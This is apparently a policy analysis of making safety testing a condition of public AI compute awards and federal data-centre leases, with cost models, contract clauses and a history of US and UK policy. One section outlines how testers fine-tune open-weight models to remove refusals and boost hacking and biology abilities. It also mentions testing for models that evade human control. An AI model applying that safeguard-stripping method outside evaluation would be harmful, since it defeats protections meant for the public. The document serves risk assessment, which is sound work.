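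Comparing each new model with the best existing one can also let the risk increase gradually. For example, a rule might allow publication if a model scores no more than five percentage points above the best open-weight model on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. Six releases that each used the full allowance would raise the best open-weight score to 62 per cent. A programme should therefore combine the comparison with a fixed ceiling, above which a model needs a full test whatever other models are available.

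### Testing a model that anyone can change

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, strong safeguards can make up for dangerous abilities. They do much less once the parameters are public, so testers need to know what the model can do without them and what a user could add. For an open-weight release, a full test could go like this:

1. The testers take the base model, or fine-tune the chat version on examples in which it answers requests that it would normally refuse.
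2. They run the usual tests of dangerous abilities, with the tools that an attacker would have.
3. They fine-tune the model further on relevant material, such as solved hacking tasks, up to an agreed budget, and test it again.
4. They do the same to the best existing open-weight model and compare the two.

Without the last step, the testers would compare a new model they had spent weeks improving with an older one they had left unchanged, and would overestimate the added risk.

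Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it estimated their worst-case risks by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the method. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model on security challenges in a coding environment. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already considered below its threshold for high risk. They were slightly better at biology than other open-weight models but did not advance the open frontier by much. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but a government institute could use the same method.

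The budget for fine-tuning largely determines what the test can find. One per cent of the start-up's 200,000 GPU hours would be 2,000 hours, worth about £2,300 at Isambard-AI's costs. A small criminal group could afford that, and a hostile state could spend a thousand times as much. The institute should state the budget in its report, because a model that passes when testers spend £2,300 might still fail if they spent £2 million.

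This kind of test takes longer. If it doubled the work on each of the ten full tests in the earlier estimate, the programme would need 19 testers a year instead of ten. Only developers who plan an open-weight release need the extra work, so the contract should require every developer to state its release plans when training starts. It should also treat a later decision to publish as a new release, because otherwise the start-up could pass a test designed for a hosted model and publish the parameters a year later.

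A public machine makes the timing easier, because the institute could fine-tune the model there before any copy left the building.

### Ways to combine testing with openness

A programme could combine the two duties in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get before the parameters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed embargo | Nothing | Ends on the same day whatever the test finds |
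| Staged release | Access for a growing group | Someone may leak a copy |
| Code and data only | Enough to check the method and rebuild the model | Protects little if rebuilding is cheap |
| Researcher access through an interface | Answers from the model, and limited changes to it | Someone has to run and monitor the service |
| Exemption below a capability line | The parameters themselves, after screening | Depends on a good screening test |

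A fixed embargo is the easiest option to write into a contract and to plan around, because the university knows when its paper can appear and the funder knows that the model will be opened. The embargo helps most when other people can use the time to reduce the risk, for example by repairing software that the model can attack. If the test finds a risk that nobody can fix in that time, the embargo only postpones it.

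In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and releases the parameters last. Heim and Anderljung suggested letting a few dozen researchers use a model first and paying them a bounty for any flaws they found. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger versions over about nine months while it watched for misuse. The early stages are safer if people use the model through an interface instead of receiving copies of the parameters. When Meta sent the parameters of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted them online about a week later.

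Publishing code and data while withholding the parameters protects a model only if rebuilding it is expensive. Repeating the 70-billion-parameter Apertus training run would cost about £5 million in computing, based on Isambard-AI's costs, which would stop most criminals but not a government. If the dangerous ability came from 2,000 GPU hours of fine-tuning a downloadable model, anyone could use the published code and data to recreate it for about £2,300. In that case the data may be the most dangerous part, and publishing it would defeat the purpose of withholding the parameters.

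Heim and Anderljung made the most detailed proposal for researcher access. They proposed that the NAIRR host models and let researchers query them through an interface, using their compute budgets. Researchers could use most models easily but would have to apply to use those with high potential for misuse. The NAIRR would limit some queries and modifications and monitor use for suspicious activity. It could also expect any model trained with its compute to be available there. This would let a university group share its work without running its own secure service.

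Many studies need only an interface to the model. Heim and Anderljung estimated that the computing for a well-known paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably cost less than $100. But an interface would not suit a hospital that has to keep patients' records on its own machines, or a start-up that wants to build a product without depending on a public service. If the interface allowed fine-tuning, users could also weaken the model's safeguards, so the operator would have to check what they were training. The proposal rested partly on a prediction that companies would become less willing to let others download their best models. Chinese developers have since released downloadable models only months behind the frontier, so an interface to a weaker publicly trained model is less attractive than it looked in 2022.

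The same submission contains an early version of a testing condition. Users of small amounts of NAIRR compute would describe their plans, sign a code of conduct, and face occasional spot checks. Large users would face a longer review, agreed policies on publication, and possibly outside audits or red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Heim and Anderljung tied the right to publish to the size of the award before a model existed, but they did not assign the tests to a government institute.

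An exemption does most to protect openness. Developers could publish immediately if screening put a model below both the fixed ceiling and the best existing open-weight model in the same field. The AI Act already treats open models somewhat like this, sparing them some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The programme could then use staged release for the few models that fail the screening, with an interface in the early stages. The contract has to say how this fits with any duty to publish:

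> The Recipient shall publish the parameters of any model it trains with the Allocated Compute within six months of completing the model. It shall not publish the parameters of a Covered Model until the Institute has reported or 60 business days after the Institute receives access, whichever comes first. After 20 business days, it may offer a Covered Model from servers it controls. If the Institute finds that publication would give users a dangerous ability that no published model already gives them, the Recipient may satisfy the duty to publish by giving researchers access through an interface.

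The longer limit replaces the general rule that the developer is free to proceed on day 21. A testing backlog would delay the release of the parameters, until that limit at most, but would not delay the product. The last sentence removes the obligation to publish without forbidding publication, so testing still only provides information. Changing "may" to "shall" would create a veto.

The clause is hard to enforce after a breach. If a developer publishes early, a court can order it to take the files down from its website but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The programme can demand repayment or refuse further compute, but these penalties may not deter a student who has just finished a degree. The programme could reduce the risk by keeping a covered model's parameters on the public machine until the test is over. That would work for models trained entirely on the public machine,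 though a developer planning a launch on its own servers would need the parameters earlier.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to have stronger safeguards for model releases that cannot be reversed, and listed the lack of them as a separate gap. It was mainly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which it called easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. It also noted that most of the leading models, open and closed, come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. A condition on access to Isambard-AI would not apply to those firms' models, but it would apply to British developers who use the machine to improve them. The programme could settle the order of testing and publication with those developers before they started training.

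## Whether developers would accept the terms

A developer that dislikes a testing clause can rent its chips from a cloud company instead. It gains by signing only if the public compute is worth more to it than the test is likely to cost:

V > dR + S + qL + bK

The compute is worth *V*. The test delays the release by *d* months, each costing the developer *R*, and takes staff time worth *S*. The chance that testing leaks the model is *q*, and a leak would cost *L*. The chance that a bad result blocks the release is *b*, and a block would cost *K*.

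For a developer that would otherwise rent compute, V is the rent it saves. A developer that can't raise the money would have to drop the project, so V is what the project is worth to it.

An allocation of 5,000 H100 chips for 30 days would be most of Isambard-AI and more than twice the largest open access award. At $2.50 per chip per hour, it would be worth $9 million. That price is slightly low. In mid-October, completed rentals from specialist cloud firms averaged $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). By late November the rental price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which would make the same allocation worth $10.6 million. The November price is about twice what an hour on one Isambard-AI chip costs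 the public.

### Three applicants

The government could offer each of three developers this $9 million allocation on condition that the developer submits the resulting model to a full test, which delays its release by a month. All the figures except the frontier company's revenue are assumptions.

- The university group plans to publish its model and earns nothing from it. A month's delay costs $20,000 in extra salaries. There is a 1 per cent chance that a bad result blocks publication, which would cost the group $1 million in future grants.
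- The start-up expects its model to earn $500,000 a month. There is a one in 1,000 chance that testing leaks the model and destroys the company, which is worth $100 million, and a 2 per cent chance of a block that costs $10 million.
- The frontier company earns as much as Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its older models keep selling during the delay, so it loses only 5 per cent of a month's revenue. A leak has the same one in 1,000 chance and would cost $10 billion. A block has a 1 per cent chance and would cost $1 billion.

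| Expected cost of the test | University group | Start-up | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's delay | $20,000 | $500,000 | $283 million |
| Staff time | $10,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Leak | About zero | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Blocked release | $10,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $40,000 | $850,000 | $304 million |
| Value of the compute | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |

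The university group and the start-up should sign, and the frontier company should refuse. For the frontier company, one day's delay costs slightly more than the whole allocation is worth. Lost revenue overstates the loss, because the company also saves the cost of running the model while it isn't selling it. But even if the lost profit were only 15 per cent of that revenue, which was Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter, the delay would cost about $42 million.

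The start-up's answer changes with a more realistic award. The 200,000 GPU hours in the earlier examples are worth $500,000 at the same price, less than the $850,000 that a full test would cost it. If the start-up could afford to rent computing time, it would need an award of at least 340,000 hours to make it worth accepting a test that was certain to happen.

If the programme screens models first, however, the start-up's model may not need a full test. If one model in four needs one, the expected cost when the start-up signs is a quarter of $850,000, or about $213,000, and the 200,000 hours are worth taking. Screening therefore makes developers more willing to sign and reduces the institute's workload.

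### Who turns the offer down

Some applicants are more likely than others to face a full test, and they know their own chances better than the programme does. A start-up building a translation model can be fairly sure that it will pass the screening, while one building an agent that finds security holes can expect to fail. With 200,000 hours on offer, a start-up does better to rent elsewhere if it puts its chance of a full test above 59 per cent ($500,000 divided by $850,000).

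This creates a selection problem. Suppose 100 start-ups each want 200,000 hours. Eighty of them have a 10 per cent chance of needing a full test, and the other 20, which work on hacking or similar subjects, have an 80 per cent chance. If all of them sign, the institute can expect to run 24 full tests, 16 of them on the riskier group's models. But the riskier start-ups expect the test to cost them $680,000, so they rent elsewhere. The institute then runs eight full tests and misses two-thirds of the models that needed one. The results might also mislead officials, since the share of models needing a full test would fall from 24 to 10 per cent without any start-up having built a safer model.

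Some of the riskier start-ups stay in the programme because they lack the money to rent chips elsewhere. If ten of the 20 can't raise the $500,000 they would need, and their projects are worth more to them than the test would cost, those ten stay and the number of full tests rises to 16. A testing condition therefore works best on risky developers with no other way to pay for compute, and public programmes already have some reason to favour such applicants.

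Universities are a partial exception to the selection problem. They have little to lose from a delay, so they are likely to accept testing readily even when their work is dangerous. For example, a biology group with a strong protein-design model could be among the applicants most useful to test and least likely to object.

Offering public compute in exchange for safety testing largely leaves out frontier companies. The UK's AI Research Resource is for public researchers, academia, and small and medium-sized firms, according to the OECD's entry on the *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). The UK government plans to invest up to £2 billion in all public compute by 2030, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full £2 billion is about two weeks of Anthropic's recent revenue. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on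 compute and infrastructure, Nolan reported.

### Whether the selection problem is fatal

One reply is that a start-up may later become a frontier company. Companies can grow fast enough, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. But a model-level condition would not cover models the company later trained on its own machines. A developer-level condition with a two-year limit might cover them if the company grew in time, but by then it could easily repay a $500,000 award. A ten-year limit would cover more future frontier companies, but it would also put off start-ups and their investors now. The reply is more convincing if start-ups that get used to testing continue it voluntarily, which is plausible but unproven.

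Land and power are a better incentive for large firms. In January 2025, White House adviser Tarun Chhabra expected leading developers to want data centres of up to five gigawatts by about 2028, Insurance Journal reported. Delays in getting capacity are already expensive. Anthropic attributed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs "significantly more" than its multi-year deals.

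A rough estimate shows how much an earlier site might be worth. If a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 chips, and each replaces short-term capacity that costs $1 an hour more, opening a month early saves:

500,000 × 730 hours × $1 = $365 million

The $2.2 billion saved by opening six months early is more than the $304 million that one test cost the frontier company above, but a lease lasts for years and covers many models. If the company launches four models a year and testing delays each by a month, testing costs it $1.2 billion a year, and the saving covers less than two years of tests. If the institute does most of its testing alongside the company's own checks and adds only two days to each launch, the annual cost falls to about $156 million, and the saving covers about 14 years. A large company might therefore accept testing in return for land if the tests rarely held up a launch.

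The other reply is that a company that already shares its models with government testers loses little by signing. The inequality should count only extra costs, and such a company already spends the staff time and runs most of the risk of a leak. It would lose the freedom to skip a test, as Anthropic did with the British institute in September 2026. If a frontier company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it will have to delay a launch by a month, that freedom is worth about $15 million a year to it, more than the $9 million allocation. It might still give up that freedom for a site worth hundreds of millions.

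### What companies have said and done

No one has directly tested whether developers would accept a testing condition. A programme would have to offer compute on those terms and record who signed, who refused and why. The available evidence shows what companies want from governments much more clearly than what they would give up to get it.

*Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly* (Parvini, 2025) reports that tech industry groups welcomed Executive Order 14141. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade group that was building a coalition of AI companies, commended the effort to build infrastructure and did not mention testing. NetChoice, another trade group, liked the access to federal land and the faster permits, but objected to "micromanaging labor and material procurement" and to the terms on energy supply, which it expected to delay projects.

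Andy Cvengros of the property company JLL told Capacity's *AI-ready America* that he expected "significant red tape" and that the data-centre industry's main concern was how soon substations and power lines would reach the sites. Komninos Chatzipapas, who founded a small AI company, said the order seemed designed for the biggest firms, although Parvini noted that the government had reserved some sites for small and medium-sized ones. None of the people Capacity quoted mentioned model testing. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (2025) also omitted testing from its summary of the main obligations, which were security, domestic sourcing, clean energy, labour and community engagement.

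This silence does not show that developers would have consented to testing. Most of these people would have built, housed or supplied data centres, so the testers would not have examined their models. They were also reacting within days to a long order that the next president might revoke, and the testing clause required only a memorandum that nobody had written. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had more at stake, had already signed voluntary agreements with the same institute. The reactions do suggest that testing was not the most alarming term in the order, and that a company might have refused a lease because of the clean-power requirement before considering the testing clause.

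Consultation responses support the idea that companies value land and power. In its comments on President Trump's AI Action Plan, the Data Center Coalition made over 30 recommendations, focusing on removing barriers to faster construction in areas such as power access, supply chains and worker training. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, wanted the plan to build on earlier efforts to open up federal AI computing and data. These requests show that governments have something to bargain with, but they don't show what companies would agree to in return.

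Business groups commented on government testing itself in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409 created the voluntary review of frontier models. TechNet applauded the order's collaborative approach, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, welcomed it. NetChoice supported the president's wider agenda but worried that a future administration could misuse the order's powers and vagueness. It was objecting to officials' discretion, which a contract with a published score and a fixed deadline would reduce, though NetChoice might well object to the contract being compulsory.

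The best British evidence on demand is the government's baseline evaluation of the AI Research Resource (2026), by the consultants London Economics. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources it took to get access, as Salmon reported, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. This suggests that many users could accept somewhat stricter terms and still benefit overall. But the terms they were judging did not require safety testing, and the survey covered only people who had chosen to apply.

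A separate study by the consultants Technopolis, which Salmon also described, found that national facilities meet around 15 per cent of British demand for advanced compute but just under a third of academic use. Industry relies heavily on commercial cloud services. The survey probably overrepresents people who already use the national machines, so true dependence on them may be lower. The pattern fits the inequality, since a university that refuses the terms may have to give up its project, while many firms can carry on with their usual supplier.

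Demand from start-ups is nevertheless strong. In three months they requested 67 million GPU hours from Sovereign AI, which would cost almost $200 million to rent at late November's price. A programme with that much demand could lose some applicants over a testing clause and still allocate all its compute. The selection problem would not show up in its usage figures, because other applicants would take the hours that the riskier ones gave up.

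Before making the clause compulsory, the programme could offer applicants a choice between two versions of the same award, one with testing and extra compute hours and one with neither, and vary the number of extra hours at random between applicants. Their choices would show roughly how many extra hours it would take for developers to accept testing. Officials could then measure the selection problem directly by comparing the projects of those who accepted testing with the projects of those who refused. A survey would be cheaper but less reliable, since most applicants would probably say whatever they thought would help their application.

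### Terms that would persuade more developers

The table shows how several possible changes would affect the start-up that has been offered 200,000 hours and is sure to need a full test. Before any change, the start-up has a shortfall of $350,000, because the test costs that much more than its compute is worth.

| Change to the terms | Worth to the start-up | Cost to the programme |
|---|---|---|
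| Release allowed after 20 business days | About $2.3 million in a very busy period | Some tests remain unfinished |
| Testing only on the public machine | Up to $100,000 | Little, if the developer trained the model there |
| Government pays up to $50 million for a leak | $50,000 | The same amount in expected payments |
| Compute available a month sooner | $500,000 | Other applicants wait longer |
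| 140,000 extra hours after a full test | $350,000 | About £160,000 of machine time |

The time limit comes first because the other figures depend on it. The start-up's costs assume a month's delay, but if developers submit several models at once, the last might wait 20 weeks before its four-week test begins. That would cost the start-up about $2.8 million in lost revenue instead of $500,000. The limit helps firms with a product to sell most and universities least, so a programme could let the institute take longer over academic models.

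Confidentiality looks less important in the table only because the assumed chance of a leak is one in 1,000. A founder who thought the chance was one in 100 would count the risk as a $1 million cost and refuse. Testing on the public machine reduces both the risk of a leak and the fear of one. A promise of compensation would also reassure the start-up's investors.

Liability protection could also mean something much broader, such as shielding a developer from lawsuits if a tested model later causes harm. That would be worth most to developers with dangerous models, so it would counteract the selection problem. But it would also give them less reason to be careful, and a one-week test that found nothing might protect a company from lawsuits by people its model injured. This protection would need legislation, because a contract between a developer and the government can't take away other people's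 right to sue. The government could more easily justify a narrower promise not to treat submitting a model as an admission that it is dangerous.

Faster allocation is an unusually attractive incentive because it makes up for the time that testing takes. A start-up that begins training a month sooner can wait a month for the test and still launch on its original date. For applicants who accept testing, the AI Research Resource could allocate larger awards as quickly as it does through its Rapid Access route, as long as it still checked what they planned to build.

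Another reason to scale the terms to the size of the award is that a full test costs a developer about the same whether it received 100,000 hours or a million. Small awards could require only screening, and the separate, lower limit for fine-tuning would still apply.

The most direct answer to the selection problem is to give extra hours only to developers whose models go on to a full test, because the hours would then go mainly to the riskier applicants, who are the most likely to refuse the terms. A university group might try to fail the screening on purpose, since a full test costs it $40,000 and the extra hours are worth $350,000. The programme could prevent that by giving universities fewer extra hours, or none.

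If a programme asked developers which of these terms they wanted, they would probably request all of them and a weaker test. Davies and Vipra recommended insulating public compute strategies from industry lobbying. Publishing one set of terms for each size of award would help, because well-connected applicants could not negotiate lighter terms in private.

None of these changes would make the $9 million allocation attractive to the frontier company, because even a two-day launch delay for testing would cost it about $18 million. To attract the company, the government would have to offer a site with a power connection and keep the offer open for the years it takes to build there.

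## Whether the conditions survive a change of government

The start-up on Isambard-AI could use its award and finish its test within a year, so one government could be in office throughout. An agreement for a site with a power connection lasts much longer. When the U.S. Department of Energy invited bids for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), it expected six to 18 months of development, one to two years of construction and at least ten years of operation. A lease of that length spans at least two presidential elections, and the president who set its terms may leave office before anyone trains a model there.

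Executive Order 14141, with its testing clause, lasted 190 days.

### From January to July 2025

Executive Order 14141 relied partly on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Neither action revoked Executive Order 14141, so the Energy and Defense Departments still had instructions to choose sites and write the ten terms into leases.

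The Energy Department kept looking for sites but missed the order's March deadline for inviting proposals. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), published in April, listed 16 possible sites but did not yet invite bids. It cited Trump's January order as the policy behind the request. The department kept the target of starting operations by the end of 2027 and suggested that leases could require companies to bear all the costs. It asked companies about cooling, nuclear power, local taxes, cybersecurity and whether they would share computing with researchers, but not about testing the models.

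This did not break the order, since the testing clause applied only to leases. But the department was using the request to work out what terms to offer, and if it had planned to require testing, it would have wanted developers' views on that.

On 23 July Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 4 revokes the Biden order without giving a reason. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected that the old order would have "saddled" data centres on federal land with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". Two of the ten lease terms did concern clean energy. Neither the new order nor the fact sheet mentions safety testing.

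The testing clause may therefore have been dropped because of the terms around it. Officials may also have disliked it and seen no advantage in saying so. They could have kept it, since in June 2025 Trump amended another of Biden's last orders, on cybersecurity, deleting some parts and leaving others in force. At the least, nobody with enough influence thought the testing clause was worth the same effort.

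The offer of land survived and became more generous. Trump's Executive Order 14318 directs the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to make sites available, and it adds the prospect of loans, grants and tax incentives. It applies to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, whatever models they produce, whereas Biden's order covered sites that could produce a frontier model.

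### What reached the solicitations

The next day, the U.S. Department of Energy chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). It invited bids for Idaho in early September, for Oak Ridge and Savannah River on 30 September, and for Paducah about a month later.

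The table follows the main terms from Biden's order to the Oak Ridge solicitation.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Request for information, April 2025 | Oak Ridge solicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Full capacity by the end of 2027 | Operation by the end of 2027 | 18 to 42 months to develop and build |
| Costs | Company pays | Company could pay | Company pays |
| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | Questions on nuclear, geothermal, fossil fuels and storage | New generation, ideally nuclear or geothermal |
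| Sharing compute | Plan to offer spare capacity to small firms | Question about sharing with researchers | Optional offer of computing to the department |
| Security | Commerce Department standards, covering model weights | Questions about physical and cyber security | Security plan, with reviews for the life of the lease |
| Model testing | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No question | None among the lease requirements |

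The Oak Ridge terms let government staff enter the site at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, but this right of entry would not entitle them to query a model running there. The company must submit a plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other security risks. The department may end the lease if it later finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

The rules on foreign influence are stricter still. The company must disclose its foreign connections, report changes within 15 business days, and give advance notice of certain new investors, directors and equipment. The department reviews these risks throughout the lease, may share its findings with other agencies, and allows no appeal against its decisions. Bidders would have found these rules at least as intrusive as signing a memorandum with a testing institute. The administration that dropped the testing clause was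 therefore willing to attach demanding conditions to federal land.

The other solicitations seem to have followed the same pattern. The law firm Perkins Coie compared all four in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* and found the same wording on the purpose of the lease. Its summary covers power, permits, finance and site clean-up, but not model testing. For Idaho, Holland & Knight (2025) told clients that the department would provide no funding and take payment mainly in cash.

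The Energy Department very probably never signed a lease with the 2025 testing clause. *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* announced the Idaho solicitation, the department's first under Trump, nearly seven weeks after the order containing the clause was revoked. The Defense Department had the same instructions for its own land, so a lease with the clause on a military base is harder to rule out.

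### The leases of 2026

By the summer of 2026 two of the four sites had partners. On 20 July the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum for Savannah River. NNSA (2026) described a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of power generation on site, using natural gas at first and nuclear power later. The selection only began negotiations over a phased lease. The announcement lists "safety and security evaluations" among the approvals still to come, but these concern the project, and it does not mention testing models.

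Nine days later the department announced a partnership for Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. The department expected the project to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) put the cost at $100 billion.

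The Department of Energy is not going ahead at Oak Ridge, at least for now. Pounds reported in August, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department was turning down the proposals it had received there because it wanted to concentrate on completing and signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio, another former enrichment site.

These leases could make testing harder to introduce later. If a company signs in 2026 without a testing term, a president who wants to add one in 2029 will need the company's consent. The government can change the law, but it may have to pay for breaking its promises. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished those rules. The Supreme Court held the government liable for damages.

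A later Energy Secretary would still have some leverage if the final leases resemble the Oak Ridge terms. Under those terms, a company could not sublet without written approval, which the department could refuse for "any justifiable reason". The Secretary could therefore refuse a sublease to an AI developer unless the developer agreed to testing. This would not work if the developer only rented computing time, because that probably isn't a sublease of the land. The Secretary could also argue that a dangerous model is one of the "other security risks" that the company must reduce. The company could reasonably reply that the security plan protects the site from attackers and doesn't cover what its customers' models can do.

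Amentum builds and runs facilities, so the models at Savannah River will probably belong to its customers, or to their customers. A testing term in Amentum's lease would have to bind those developers too, which the 2025 clause did not do.

### Why the institute outlasted the clause

The institute named in the clause survived the change of government, though the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on hacking, biological and chemical risks. The department also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign regulation it considered a burden on American companies.

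The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST in 2023 without a founding statute, and could have closed it without asking Congress. Instead, the Trump administration gave it more work. On the day Trump revoked the clause that required testing, his administration published the AI Action Plan, which assigned seventeen tasks to the institute, by then called CAISI.

The memorandums that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 also outlasted the change of president. Both companies kept working with the institute in 2025, and three more developers made agreements with it in 2026. A memorandum has less legal force than an executive order, but these lasted longer because both sides still wanted what they provided. The companies got expert testing and good relations with Washington, and the government got early information about new models at little cost. No company or official had a similar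 reason to defend testing as a condition of a lease, since no company had yet signed one and no official was yet using the results.

Legal form matters more once one side wants to leave. The table shows what it takes to end a testing duty in each form.

| Legal form | How it ends | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs another | Executive Order 14141 lasted 190 days |
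| Memorandum of understanding | Either side stops cooperating | The 2024 agreements outlasted a change of president |
| Regulation | The agency issues a new rule | The Biden order's planned security rules for leased sites lost their basis before they were due |
| Signed lease | It expires, both sides amend it, or one side ends it under its terms | No known lease contained the clause |
| Statute | Congress repeals it, or it expires | The ban on listed foreign entities passed into Trump's solicitations |

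A regulation is usually hard to undo, because the agency has to publish its plan and consider public comments. But the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about public property and contracts from that process. A testing rule for federal leases might be exempt, in which case a new Secretary could withdraw it almost as quickly as a president can revoke an executive order.

The ban on foreign entities is the best evidence for writing a condition into a statute. The Oak Ridge solicitation takes its definition of a banned entity from the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in 2022. Part of that definition refers to a list of Chinese military companies under the defence authorisation act for 2021. Trump had vetoed that act, for reasons unrelated to the list, and Congress overrode him. Five years later, his Energy Department used the list to screen bidders.

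The comparison with the testing clause isn't entirely fair, because this administration wanted to keep Chinese companies off federal land anyway and might have written the same ban without any statute. But even an Energy Secretary who disliked the ban would have had to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas removing the testing clause required no one else's agreement.

In Britain, too, the testing body has proved more durable than its legal basis would suggest. A Conservative government founded UK AISI in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The public computing projects that a condition would depend on were less secure. In August 2024 the new government shelved its predecessor's plans to spend £500 million on the AI Research Resource and £800 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh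 machine in June 2025, so a testing condition attached to it, however well drafted, would have had nothing to apply to for ten months.

### A lease signed in June 2025

If the Energy Department had kept to Biden's schedule and a company had signed a lease on 16 June 2025 with the testing clause copied into it, the institute's name in the clause would already have been out of date for about two weeks. Five weeks after the signing, Trump would have revoked the order that required the clause.

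The lease would have survived the revocation of the order because the company's duties came from the contract it had signed. It would also have survived the renaming of the institute, which would have mattered little because the company's memorandum was to be with the Commerce Department, and the head of the institute was only the department's representative.

The administration seems to have accepted that signed contracts limit what a new policy can do. On the same day in July, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required agencies to buy only language models meeting his standards of truthfulness and neutrality. New contracts had to include those standards. Agencies were to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable and consistent with contract terms", according to the National Law Review's *From Data Centers to Ideology* (2025). A company with a signed lease would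 probably have had similar protection against new demands.

But a change in the institute's mission could have made the clause ineffective without anyone breaching it. The clause allowed the government to assess national-security and other significant risks but did not require it to assess any. CAISI could have tested the company's models for hacking and ignored signs that they could evade control without breaking the lease. If it had stopped testing American models altogether, the company would have been very unlikely to sue to have the tests resumed.

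A contract protects each party if the other changes its mind, but the two sides could also have agreed to delete the clause. That would have saved the company some trouble and brought the department's lease into line with the president's policy. A researcher or local resident who objected would probably have had no right to sue.

If nobody had deleted the clause, a president taking office in 2029 could have told CAISI to resume testing, and the company would still have been bound by what it signed in 2025. But the company might have argued that the government had given up the right by making no request for four years. And because the clause required only that the company sign a memorandum, the company might already have met it by signing one in 2025, which the government then let lapse.

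Companies will more readily agree to testing terms that a later government might drop. The frontier company in the earlier example expected testing to cost it $1.2 billion a year if each test delayed a launch by a month. If it thought there was an even chance that the next president would drop the clause before its first test, its expected cost would fall to $600 million a year. A government that makes its terms last may therefore have to offer more land, more power or a faster connection in return.

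### Making the terms last

A drafter can deal with changes of name and mission by describing the tester's job and providing a substitute:

> "The Institute" means the US AI Safety Institute or any federal body that later evaluates AI models for serious risks, including those listed in Schedule A. If no such body accepts a Covered Model for testing within 15 business days, the Company shall have an evaluator named in Schedule B test it for those risks, and shall send the results to the Department. A decision not to test one model does not waive the right to test later ones.

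The first sentence would have continued to cover the American institute after both of its name changes. Under the second, testing continues even if the government loses interest, because the company has to arrange the test without waiting for a request. This costs the company more, and private evaluators can also close or change direction, so Schedule B should name several and explain how to replace them. The last sentence addresses the argument about years of silence.

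The list of risks in Schedule A matters as much as the list of testers. Without a list of risks, a new government could satisfy the clause by testing only for the risks it cared about. The entries would have to be fairly general, such as "helping users attack computer networks" or "evading human control", because detailed tests would go out of date long before the lease ended.

The company and the department could still agree to delete the clause. The lease could require them to publish any amendment 60 days before it takes effect, which would give Congress and the press time to object. But the company and the department could also agree to remove the notice period, so only a law can reliably prevent them from deleting the clause.

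Congress could pass a statute requiring testing in every lease of federal land for a large AI data centre. The statute would also settle whether the Energy Department's power to lease land under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 extends to conditions on software. The proposals in Congress for a federal AI regulator would cover developers whether or not they used federal land, so a lease term would matter less if they passed.

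A statute can still fail in practice. Congress has already let the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information lapse once. A president who disliked testing could leave the institute without a permanent head, request little money for it and let the testing queue grow until companies released their models untested. A law could limit the damage by requiring a yearly public count of the models submitted, tested and released without a test. Officials might ignore the count, but they would have trouble hiding how many models had skipped testing.

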